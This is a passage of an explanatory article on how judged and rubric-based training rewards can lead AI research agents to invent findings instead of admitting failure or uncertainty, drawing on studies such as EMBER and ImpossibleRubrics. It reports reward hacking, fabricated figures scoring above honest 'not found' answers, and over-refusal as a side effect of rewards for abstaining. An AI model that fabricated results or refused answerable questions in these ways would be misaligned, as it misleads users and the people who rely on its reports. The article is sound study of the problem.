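# Judged rewards that penalize AI research agents for admitting failure or uncertainty

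## How research agents are trained on a judge's score, and when guessing pays

A research agent is a language model that works on a question over many steps, searching, reading sources or running experiments, and then writes an answer or a report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientific work, describes agents that search the literature as working in a loop: the agent plans sub-queries, retrieves and reads sources, updates its working state, and repeats these steps until it can write the report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such systems. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), an openly published agent of this type, has four actions: think, call a tool, cite and answer. The model picks one action at a time. Any tool output is added to the model's context for the next step, and the run ends when the model picks "answer".

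Sometimes an agent's search doesn't find an answer. For example, a user asks how far a drug lowers blood pressure in patients over eighty, and no trial has measured it. The agent can report that it found no such trial, which is an honest null result if it really looked. It can also supply a plausible figure, which is fabrication, meaning content presented as found or done when it was not. The report with the figure looks better to a reader who does not check it.

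How developers scored an agent's output during training partly determines which of the two reports it tends to write. For long reports, the score often comes from a second language model, which may be no better than the hurried reader at noticing that the figure has no source. Whether such scores teach agents to fill gaps with plausible content is an empirical question, but the incentive that might lead them to do so is simple to write down.

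### Why a report needs a judge

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces outputs, a reward function gives each output a number, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When a question has a short, definite answer, the reward function can compare the model's answer with a stored correct one. This is called an answer-matching reward. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on mechanical rewards like this. A rule checked the final result in mathematics, and a compiler ran the code against test cases in programming.

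A report has no answer key, and two good reports on the same question may hardly share a sentence. Shao and colleagues add that users rarely spell out what a good answer would contain, and that checking one often takes current information from outside the model. Developers of open research agents had therefore mostly trained them on short questions, hoping the skill would carry over to long reports. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for building training data, points out that to move from short factual answers to long reports, reinforcement learning needs tasks with reliable criteria for judging the result.

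To train agents on open-ended research tasks, developers usually use a judge, a language model that scores another model's output. A judged reward is a training reward computed from the judge's score rather than from a check against a known answer. Commercial developers use both kinds of reward. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained its agent on some tasks with known answers and on more open-ended tasks with grading criteria, and used a model that reasons step by step to grade both.

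### From rubric to reward

Those grading criteria form a rubric: a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general recipe, which is to score each criterion, multiply by its weight and add up. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that also handles faults. Criteria with positive weights describe things the response should contain, and criteria with negative weights describe things it should not. The judge marks each one yes or no, and the reward is

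reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

which always lies between 0 and 1.

A made-up rubric for the blood-pressure question might give 10 points for stating the size of the effect in patients over eighty, 5 for describing the side effects, and 5 for naming the relevant trials. Recommending a dose without support is a fault with weight −5. The absolute weights sum to 25. If the agent covers the side effects and the trials, avoids the fault, and admits that it found no figure for the effect, its report scores (5 + 5 + 5)/25 = 0.6. The same report with an invented figure scores 25/25 = 1 if the judge accepts the figure.

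In *DR Tulu* the judge can also give half marks, and the formula divides by the positive weights alone, so a fault subtracts from the total and a bad report can score below zero. Under this formula, the honest report would score 10/20 = 0.5 and the invented one would still score 1. Neither formula has a separate term for truth, so truth affects the score only when a criterion covers it and the judge can tell whether the claim is true. An agent has much more room to invent a figure when the criterion requires only "the size of the effect" than when it states the correct figure.

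### How the score changes the model

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a lower-memory variant of an older algorithm, PPO. Mahmoud and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both train with it.

1. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt. Guo and colleagues used groups of 16.
2. The reward function, here the judge with its rubric, gives each output a score.
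3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. An update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two brakes keep the change small: a cap on how much any one update can gain from shifting an output's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

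Suppose the policy writes four reports on the blood-pressure question. Three are honest and score 0.6, and one contains the invented figure and scores 1. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the report with the invented figure gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each honest one gets about −0.6. The update makes the policy less likely to write the honest reports because the other one scored higher, even though 0.6 is not a bad score in itself.

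If all four reports had been honest, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works through this case. (Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.3 and −0.1, with the same signs.) Honest reports therefore get no advantage when the whole group is honest, and a negative one as soon as the group includes a rewarded invention. Inventions don't have to be common for that to happen. A policy that invents a figure in one report out of twenty has about a 56% chance of doing so at least once in a group of 16.

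The advantage also applies to the whole output, so the update reinforces the invented sentence together with the sound paragraphs around it. Under some conditions, the same comparison within the group can cancel a penalty that a developer has added to deter invention.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better, and a judge leaves more room for it than a compiler does. Guo and colleagues warn that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, they used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

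Judges sometimes give credit they should not. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, on answers to medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini, the sort of cheap judge that developers often use for training, marked a criterion as met against the panel's vote in 10.3% of its medical judgments and 19.8% of its science judgments. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. One recurring error was giving credit for a claim the response had never made. These rates cover ordinary criteria and answers, and the rates for invented figures on questions where the evidence is missing could be much higher or lower.

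### Why a blank answer loses

An agent without good evidence can abstain or hedge instead of inventing an answer. Abstaining means declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know" or that the evidence is insufficient. An agent hedges when it states a claim with words or numbers that express uncertainty about it. Hedging is useful to a reader only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its claims are right. About 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true.

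The best-known argument that ordinary scoring discourages abstention comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Call the chance of being right p. A guess then earns p points on average and a blank earns 0, so a guess is better whenever p is above zero, however slightly. Their formal version holds for any beliefs the test-taker may have about the answer: as long as some response might be correct, abstaining is never the best choice. (They also trace the origin of such errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and will get some rarely mentioned facts wrong even if the text contains no errors.)

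Search raises p for many questions but does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that when search fails to turn up a confident answer, the scoring still rewards guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

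Their target is the scoring of benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining. Benchmarks affect a model's behavior indirectly, because developers pick the data, methods and models that score well. A training reward affects it more directly, because the grade is used to update the model. *EchoSpec* (2026), a study of search agents, applies the same reasoning to answer-matching rewards and finds that abstention on questions with deleted evidence fell steeply within 100 training steps.

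Evidence from a deployed product is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that its deep research model often failed to choose "unknown" on ambiguous questions in a social bias test, where it was the correct answer, and scored only 63% on those questions. This fits the explanation that models learn to guess because, as on an exam, guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty. But o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model that was not built to write research reports, behaved similarly, so rewards for reports are unlikely to be the only cause.

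### A price for wrong answers

The remedy is an old one from human exams: take points off for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero exactly when p > L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only from those more than t sure can therefore work backwards. Setting L/(1 + L) = t and solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t). With that penalty, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

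| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t) | Average score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3. An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. Answering then earns p points on average, so it scores higher than abstaining when p is greater than t.

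Error penalties were not new, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. A model given this information can answer freely when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large. They call this behavioral calibration, and an outsider can check it by comparing answers and errors across several penalties, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under plain accuracy, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61 and GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question announced half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised the average score of all four models.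 On the penalty scale, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. When the credit for abstaining was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, every model without the safeguard scored below zero on that scale, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The experiment is good evidence that the scoring rule determines which method looks better, but it involved no training, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from the new rule.

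The scheme also assumes that each response is correct, incorrect or an abstention, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet handle hedges such as "I would guess". It is even harder to apply to a report, which may contain a hundred claims, some solid and some hedged, along with a few unmentioned gaps. The grader also usually has no list of which claims are true.

### The same arithmetic for one criterion

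The exam calculation carries over to a single line of a rubric. What follows is an illustration, with numbers that come from no experiment.

Let the criterion, say "states the size of the effect", be worth w points. The agent has found no figure. If it invents one, the judge gives credit with probability q. The rubric also contains a penalty of v points for unsupported claims, and the judge detects the invention, and so applies the penalty, with probability d. If the agent writes "not found" instead, it earns a share h of the criterion's points. On average, invention earns qw − dv and honesty earns hw, so invention pays when

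qw − dv > hw

Let w = 10, q = 0.8, d = 0.2 and v = 10, with no credit for an honest "not found" (h = 0). An invented answer then scores 8 − 2 = 6 points, and an honest "not found" scores 0. If the judge instead catches half of the inventions (d = 0.5) and gives half marks for "not found" (h = 0.5), an invented answer scores 8 − 5 = 3 points and an honest "not found" scores 5.

With these numbers, honesty scores higher than invention only if both changes are made. Better detection alone leaves invention ahead by 3 to 0, and half marks for honesty alone leave it ahead by 6 to 5. If honesty earns nothing, the judge has to catch more than 80% of inventions for honesty to score higher. Half marks lower that threshold to 30%, so partial credit for admitting a gap can make up for a mediocre judge. Dividing by the total weight, as the rubric formulas do, shrinks both scores by the same factor and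 doesn't change which is higher.

Suppose that the judge penalizes exactly those inventions it does not credit, so that d = 1 − q, that honesty scores zero, and that the penalty is v = wt/(1 − t), as derived above. Inventing a result then has a higher expected score than honesty when q > t. This is the exam rule with the chance that the answer is right replaced by q, the chance that the judge credits it. A fabricated figure with almost no chance of being correct can still clear a threshold of 0.75 if the judge credits it four times out of five. Raising the penalty therefore helps only to the extent that the judge can distinguish invention from evidence.

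A generous reward for "not found" can also teach an agent to over-refuse, which means abstaining when the evidence supports an answer. Suppose the agent has found a genuine figure in an obscure source, and the judge credits it with probability 0.7 and wrongly flags it as unsupported with probability 0.3. Reporting the figure earns an expected 7 − 3 = 4 points, while answering "not found" earns 5. An agent trained on that reward could end up writing reports that are safe but not very useful.

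All of this is conditional on quantities that somebody has to measure, which leaves three questions:

- Do judges in fact score an invented answer above an honest "not found"?
- Does a policy trained on their scores learn to invent? It need not, since the rest of the reward may pull the other way and some policies may seldom try an invention in the first place.
- Can a reward take away the profit from invention without teaching over-refusal?

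Invented content in commercial systems' reports is only weak evidence about when guessing raises a score, because outsiders rarely know what reward the systems were trained on. OpenAI's account of how it graded its deep research model during training, for example, is two sentences long.

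## Do judges mark down answers that express uncertainty?

The most direct test would give a judge two reports on a question whose answer can't be found, one that makes up a figure and one that admits it couldn't find one. Most researchers have run a simpler test, in which they add words of doubt to an answer without changing what it claims and see whether the judge's verdict changes. This measures how much judges penalize hedging, but not how much they might penalize an agent for admitting that it found no answer.

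### EMBER

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests this. Its question-answering part uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions, and that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of each answer, one with a phrase of confidence such as "I am certain" and one with a phrase of doubt such as "I'm not sure". The twenty phrases of each kind were those that *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had found language models used most often. GPT-4o was told not to change the meaning, and people checked the results and edited about 2% of them. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and had to mark that version correct or incorrect.

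The other part has 823 instructions, such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds, each with a correct response and a plausible wrong one. The judge had to pick the correct response. The researchers tried all nine combinations of plain, confident and doubtful wording for the two responses. They ran each comparison in both orders because judges often favor a response for its position.

They tested five judges, all from 2023 or 2024. The table's first three columns of percentages cover GPT-4's 844 correct answers. The last two show how often the judge picked the correct response over a wrong one in plain wording.

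| Judge | Accepted, plain | Accepted, confident words | Accepted, words of doubt | Picked, plain | Picked, words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

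Judges nearly always mark answers down for words of doubt, but the size of the penalty varies a lot. GPT-4-turbo even accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained doubt. With GPT-4o as the judge, doubt lowered the acceptance rate by 19 points for GPT-4's correct answers but only 6.6 for Bing's. Yet GPT-4o was the most robust of the five judges in the pairwise test, so a judge's robustness on one task is evidently a poor guide to its robustness on another.

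Most of the judges liked plain statements best, statements with added words of confidence next, and statements with words of doubt least. But a plain statement already sounds confident to a reader. In an experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 25 people saw the openings of a chatbot's answers to hard trivia questions and decided whether to rely on the chatbot or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or confident, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt.

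GPT-4o accepted 17.9% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly and 11.4% when they expressed doubt. A policy trained on these verdicts would therefore earn more reward by deleting its hedges, whether its answer was right or wrong.

The effect can also reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding words of doubt to GPT-4o's responses lowered that to 22.8%. Warning the judge that such phrases may deceive, or having it reason step by step, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

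One weakness of EMBER is that some of its phrases for expressing doubt arguably change the answer. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" accounts for about 10% of the doubtful insertions, "seems unlikely" for 7% and "I don't know" for 4%. A judge that treats "I don't know, but it's Paris" as a non-answer is not obviously wrong. Still, GPT-4-turbo handled the same phrases, and so did people. Three groups of three annotators each marked 100 answers, with a different wording for each group. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for doubtful ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the phrases didn't make people reject correct answers.

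### Newer judges

All five judges tested in EMBER are now obsolete, and there appears to be no published rerun of the benchmark on judges from 2025 or 2026.

The nearest substitute is JudgeBiasBench, introduced in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which measures twelve biases, including a preference for assertive wording. The researchers started with pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the preferred response less assertive and the other more assertive. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten responses, and the researchers kept only the 351 of 500 pairs on which it still agreed with the human preference. A judge's score is the share of its originally correct verdicts that flip after the rewriting.

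The share flipped was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.0% for Kimi K2, 10.3% for o4-mini and 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only judge in both benchmarks, flipped 35.3%, so strong general models from 2025 seem much harder to sway. Small models still do badly. Qwen3-8B flipped 17.7%, and Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, flipped 68.4%. The small models may be more relevant, since developers often train against a cheap judge.

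Both responses changed at once, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the effect comes from the doubt expressed in the better one. The filter probably removed some of the pairs that would have fooled a strong judge, which makes the bias look smaller. But some flips are noise. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times.

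### Reward models trained on human preferences

Many chatbots learned from a reward model instead of a prompted judge. Developers show people pairs of responses, record which response in each pair they prefer, and train a model to give the preferred response a higher score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that score is the training reward.

Zhou and colleagues, whose 2024 study supplied EMBER's phrases, identified RLHF as a key contributor to overconfident wording in language models and found that human annotators were biased against text expressing uncertainty. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models put confidence into words, the reward models in Zhou's study scored plain statements higher than statements with confident words, and gave negative scores to statements with words of doubt. EMBER's judges favored the three kinds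 of statement in the same order.

EMBER's human annotators showed almost no such bias, but they were judging whether a response matched a reference answer. People who compare two responses for a preference dataset usually have no reference answer and can choose the response that sounds better.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested confidence expressed in numbers instead of words. They appended a confidence score to two copies of the same response, between 7 and 10 on one copy and between 0 and 3 on the other. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the response. The researchers also compared language models before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions. The earlier versions stated a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly stated high ones. In the researchers' own training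 runs, standard RLHF made calibration worse while generally raising accuracy. These results are evidence of how RLHF changes a policy's stated confidence, but they don't show that the policy invents more.

In the newest measurement, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions with known answers, mostly multiple choice. Each answer was either plain or began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had this hedge and the wrong answer was plain, the rate at which the reward models scored the correct answer higher fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, the rate fell by 27 points to about 46%, so it scored the plain wrong answer higher more often than not.

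Hedging seldom paid when the answer was wrong, either. On grade-school mathematics, the same model scored a hedged wrong answer above the identical answer without the hedge only 0.7% of the time. (There was one exception among the twenty combinations of model and dataset: a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the hedged version 63% of the time on one set of questions.)

Surprisingly, this Skywork model did well on JudgeBiasBench, where it flipped only 6.3% of its correct verdicts. The most likely explanation is answer length. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, each answer is a single line and the hedge makes up much of it, whereas JudgeBiasBench uses full chatbot responses that differ in many other ways. A research report is more like those full responses. But a judge that checks one rubric criterion may be looking for a single sentence, in which case the short-answer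 result could be more relevant.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it. The average penalty for each model was then between −3.6 and 1.8 points, with no meaningful loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. So most of the penalty was unnecessary for recognizing good answers. It is less clear whether such a repair would survive training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can redirect training pressure toward another, and it lists hallucinated supporting details and overconfidence among the known biases in reward models.

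### When a judge should mark down doubt

Some hedges deserve a lower score. If several large trials show that a drug lowers blood pressure, a report that says it "may possibly" do so is less useful than one that says it does. If a rubric forbids all hedging, a judge that penalizes it is following instructions, and the rubric is at fault.

Fein and colleagues allow for this in their definition of an unbiased reward model. On questions within its ability, they want it to rank answers in this order, with ties allowed:

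1. correct and plain
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

By this standard, a judge is biased if it scores a plain wrong answer above a hedged one, whether the hedged answer is right or wrong, and they found that judges do this. Scoring a hedged correct answer below a plain correct one is not bias. EMBER's pairwise test meets the same standard because its judge chose between a correct response and a wrong one.

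A judge that can't check an answer has a better reason to mark down doubt, because doubt is some evidence that the answer is wrong. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had nine language models answer multiple-choice questions, the answers with confident wording were right 53% of the time and those that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. A judge that knows nothing else about two such answers should favor the confident one. I don't think this reason applies to EMBER's question-answering part, where the judge had the reference answer.

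The link between confident wording and correctness also weakens once the judge's score becomes a training reward, because the policy can drop its hedges without getting any more answers right. The judge then can't use confident wording to tell which answers are correct.

### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Unlike a hedged answer, "I don't know" gives no answer at all. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing depends on how tests treat such responses. In mid-2025 they reviewed ten prominent benchmarks. They took most of them from two public leaderboards and added SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". Several are multiple-choice tests without that option, and SWE-bench scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty patch.

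Language models help grade four of the ten benchmarks, so a bluff can sometimes earn credit even when the answer is wrong. Some benchmarks do reward "I don't know", including a social bias test. But HELM, the framework that includes this test, lists it on a separate safety leaderboard, not on its main one.

WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks with partial credit, and its grading is the closest to how reports are graded. A language model scores responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, a response that "does not help the user solve the problem meaningfully" gets a 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as "factual errors, hallucinations, missing key information" gets a 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" may score below a fair response that contains hallucinations. They did not test this by running the judge on such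 responses.

Their inference is plausible for a response that says only "I don't know". But a research report that answers most of a question and admits one gap would probably count as a fair response with key information missing. It would then get a 5 or 6, the same as a report that fills the gap with a hallucination the judge detects. If the judge misses the hallucination, the report containing it scores higher.

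## When the scoring rubric itself rewards an unsupported answer

A judge that follows its rubric exactly can still score an invented answer above an honest one if the rubric asks for something the evidence can't supply. The made-up rubric for the blood-pressure question did this by giving points for a figure that no trial had measured. The judge's own bias toward answering may add to the problem. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that reward models often score an attempted answer higher than an abstention, even when the text they are given contains too little to support any answer.

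To measure how much damage a rubric does, researchers need tasks for which they know in advance what an honest answer looks like. ImpossibleRubrics, a benchmark from September 2026, includes 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied documents cannot support, and 48 controls that have a proper answer. It tests language-model-written rubrics, which developers increasingly use as training rewards because experts are slow and expensive.

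### Tasks with no supported answer

Each task consists of a request and a packet of documents. In 158 of the 169 tasks, all the documents come from the real web, and in the other 11, at least one is synthetic. The tasks fall into six kinds. The examples in the table were invented to fit the blood-pressure question.

| Kind of impossibility | Example |
|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | The user asks how far the drug lowers blood pressure in patients over eighty, and no trial in the packet included them |
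| Conflicting objectives | The user wants one accurate figure without caveats, but the trials measured different things |
| Impossible exhaustiveness | The user wants a list of every trial ever run, and the packet contains only some of them |
| Missing support for a citation | The user wants a source for the claim that the drug prevents strokes, and no document supports it |
| Counterevidence trap | The user wants an argument that the drug is safe, and a document in the packet reports serious harm |
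| False premise | The user asks why the regulator withdrew the drug, which it never did |

Every impossible task has a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must contain and must not claim. One certificate requires a warning that the evidence comes from a small study of a single organization. Another, for a task about American high-school graduation rates, requires the 79% rate for 2010–11 and a note that two of the rates come from different estimation methods.

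A certificate takes the place of the stored correct answer in an answer-matching reward. A checker can use it to test whether an answer claims more than these documents support, without needing the true answer about the drug or the schools.

### How the test works

Each test involves four language models.

1. A rubric writer receives the task and writes a rubric for it. Nothing in its instructions hints that the task is impossible. Eleven models took this role.
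2. An attacker, usually a Claude Opus model, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as high as possible, with instructions to disregard honesty.
3. A judge, a Claude Haiku model, uses the rubric to score the attacker's answer and an honest answer that the developers had prepared.
4. A verifier, again a Claude Opus model, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) already used an attacker of this kind. GPT-4o wrote answers meant to satisfy a rubric while being poor in ways the rubric didn't cover, then graded them from 0 to 10. ImpossibleRubrics replaces this grade of general quality with the certificate.

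A rubric counts as exploited when two things are true of the attacker's answer: it violates the certificate, and the judge scores it at least as high as the honest answer. Writing J for the judge's score, a* for the attacker's answer and a₀ for the honest one, the rubric is exploited when

J(a*) ≥ J(a₀) and a* violates the certificate.

A tie therefore counts against the rubric, but ties decided very few cases.

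The score comparison in this definition excludes few answers. In the 2,100 tests for which detailed records survive, 522 of the attacker's answers violated the certificate, and 514 of those scored at least as high as the honest answer. The comparison favored the attacker, which had read the rubric, while the developers had fixed the honest answer beforehand. In practice, the exploit rate measures how often a rubric leads an attacker to make an unsupported claim. It does not show whether an honest answer written with the same rubric in hand could have scored as well.

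### The ivermectin task

One task concerns ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people took for COVID-19. It draws on a 2022 Cochrane review, *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19*, which included 11 trials with 3,409 participants. None of the trials tested whether the drug prevents infection. Among hospital patients, the best estimate was that ivermectin cut deaths by 40%, but this was based on 230 people, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 86% fewer deaths to two and a half times as many.

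The user's request nevertheless allowed no caveats, and the rubric matched it by giving points for the figure 0.0% and additional points for not hedging. The attacker's unsupported answer met these criteria and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

The judge was following its rubric, so a better judge would not have helped the honest ivermectin answer. In a separate check on 60 attacks, the developers kept the rubric and the answers fixed and changed only the judge, using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The verdict on whether the rubric was exploited never changed. Only ten of the attacks violated their certificates, however, so the check could have missed a modest effect.

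*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine types. It counts penalizing reasonable caveats as a fault, except where the prompt itself imposes the strictness. By that rule, the ivermectin rubric's penalty for hedging is legitimate, because the user had asked for that strictness.

The exception makes sense for requirements like the exact names of fields in a data file, which is one of the examples given, but it makes less sense for evidence. A user can decide how long an answer should be and whether it is a number or a paragraph, but not whether the number is true. The points for 0.0% are harder to defend than the penalty for hedging. The same classification also covers rubrics that build in a false assumption.

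A quick review by another model would probably not catch such a rubric. Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics, damaged copies in eight known ways, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the damage. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound. One kind of damage removed the reference values or sources needed to check the facts a criterion demanded, leaving it similar to "states the size of the effect." The model identified none of the 60 rubrics damaged this way. A simple statistical classifier, given 17 measurements of how each rubric had changed, named the damage correctly 75% of the time. But those measurements require the undamaged original, which a developer with a freshly generated rubric doesn't have.

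### How often the rubrics failed

The developers ran the whole procedure on 150 tasks, 25 of each kind, and on a harder set of 45.

| Rubric writer | Exploited, 150 tasks (%) | Exploited, 45 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6, three variants | 10–11 | 42, 42 and 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17 | 69 |
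| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 | 82 |

The right-hand column is weak evidence of how common bad rubrics are. The developers chose the hard tasks because at least two reference models had already written exploitable rubrics for them, which guaranteed high rates. The column is more useful for comparing writers, though small differences between them are not meaningful.

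Whether a rubric can be exploited also depends heavily on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, the attacker exploited some and not others on 27 of the 45 tasks. The average exploitation rate fell from 71% to 63%. The same model evidently writes both sound and faulty rubrics for the same task, so a developer who generates only one per question could get either.

How often a rubric was exploited depended more on the kind of task than on which model wrote the rubric. The developers broke down the results on the 150 tasks by kind for three of these models. When the evidence was insufficient, the attacker exploited 52% of the rubrics written by Opus 4.8 and 60% of those written by each of Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Tasks with conflicting objectives had the next highest rates, at 16% to 24%. The rates for all other kinds were at most 16%, and the attacker exploited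 no rubrics for tasks with false premises.

This is a problem for research agents, because they face insufficient evidence after a failed search. The overall rates of 8% to 26% are averages across that situation and five others that rubric writers mostly handle well. The figures are rough, with 25 tasks of each kind, but a rate of over half is far above Opus 4.8's average of 13%.

### Specific criteria, generic criteria and certificates

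Tailoring rubrics to each task did not reliably make them safer than a generic one. The developers tried a single generic rubric on all 45 hard tasks. It asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalized hedging, and the attacker exploited it 64% of the time. Seven of the eleven models did worse than that with rubrics written for each task.

The developers' explanation is that attackers can learn which claim to make up from a tailored criterion such as "state the threshold". The ivermectin rubric fits this explanation well. But the comparison is unfair to the tailored rubrics, because the developers selected the hard tasks for defeating such rubrics and selected none for defeating the generic one. Four of the seven worse results, from 67% to 71%, are also well within the margin of error of the generic rubric's 64%. And Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models wrote tailored rubrics that did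 better than the generic one. Specific criteria are dangerous when they require a claim that the evidence doesn't support, but there is no sign that specificity itself is harmful.

The most specific rubrics of all had the best record. For each hard task the developers turned the certificate into a rubric, with points for the required honest behavior and an automatic zero for any unsupported claim. The attacker exploited none of the 45. So these tasks do admit a rubric under which honesty is the best strategy, at least against this attacker. (A true failure rate of up to about 6% would still be compatible with 0 out of 45.)

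That is encouraging, but a developer couldn't use this method at scale. A certificate already records that the task is impossible and lists the claims to forbid, whereas a developer generating rubrics for thousands of open research questions usually doesn't know which ones have no answer. The verifier also relied on the same certificate, so neither side would have noticed a mistake in it.

An easier remedy is to tell the rubric writer to reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalize overclaiming. The developers tested this general instruction with three writers on the hard tasks, without revealing that the tasks were impossible.

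| Rubric writer | Exploited without the instruction | Exploited with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 49% |

All three rates fell, but only the drop for Sonnet 5 is hard to attribute to chance, and it would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing three models. Most of the improvement came on tasks with insufficient evidence, where the total number of exploited rubrics across the three writers fell from 31 to 20. On tasks with conflicting objectives, it fell only from 27 to 23. Adding the instruction takes so little effort that developers might as well include it, but between a fifth and a half of the rubrics for these tasks remained exploitable.

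### How much the rates depend on the verifier

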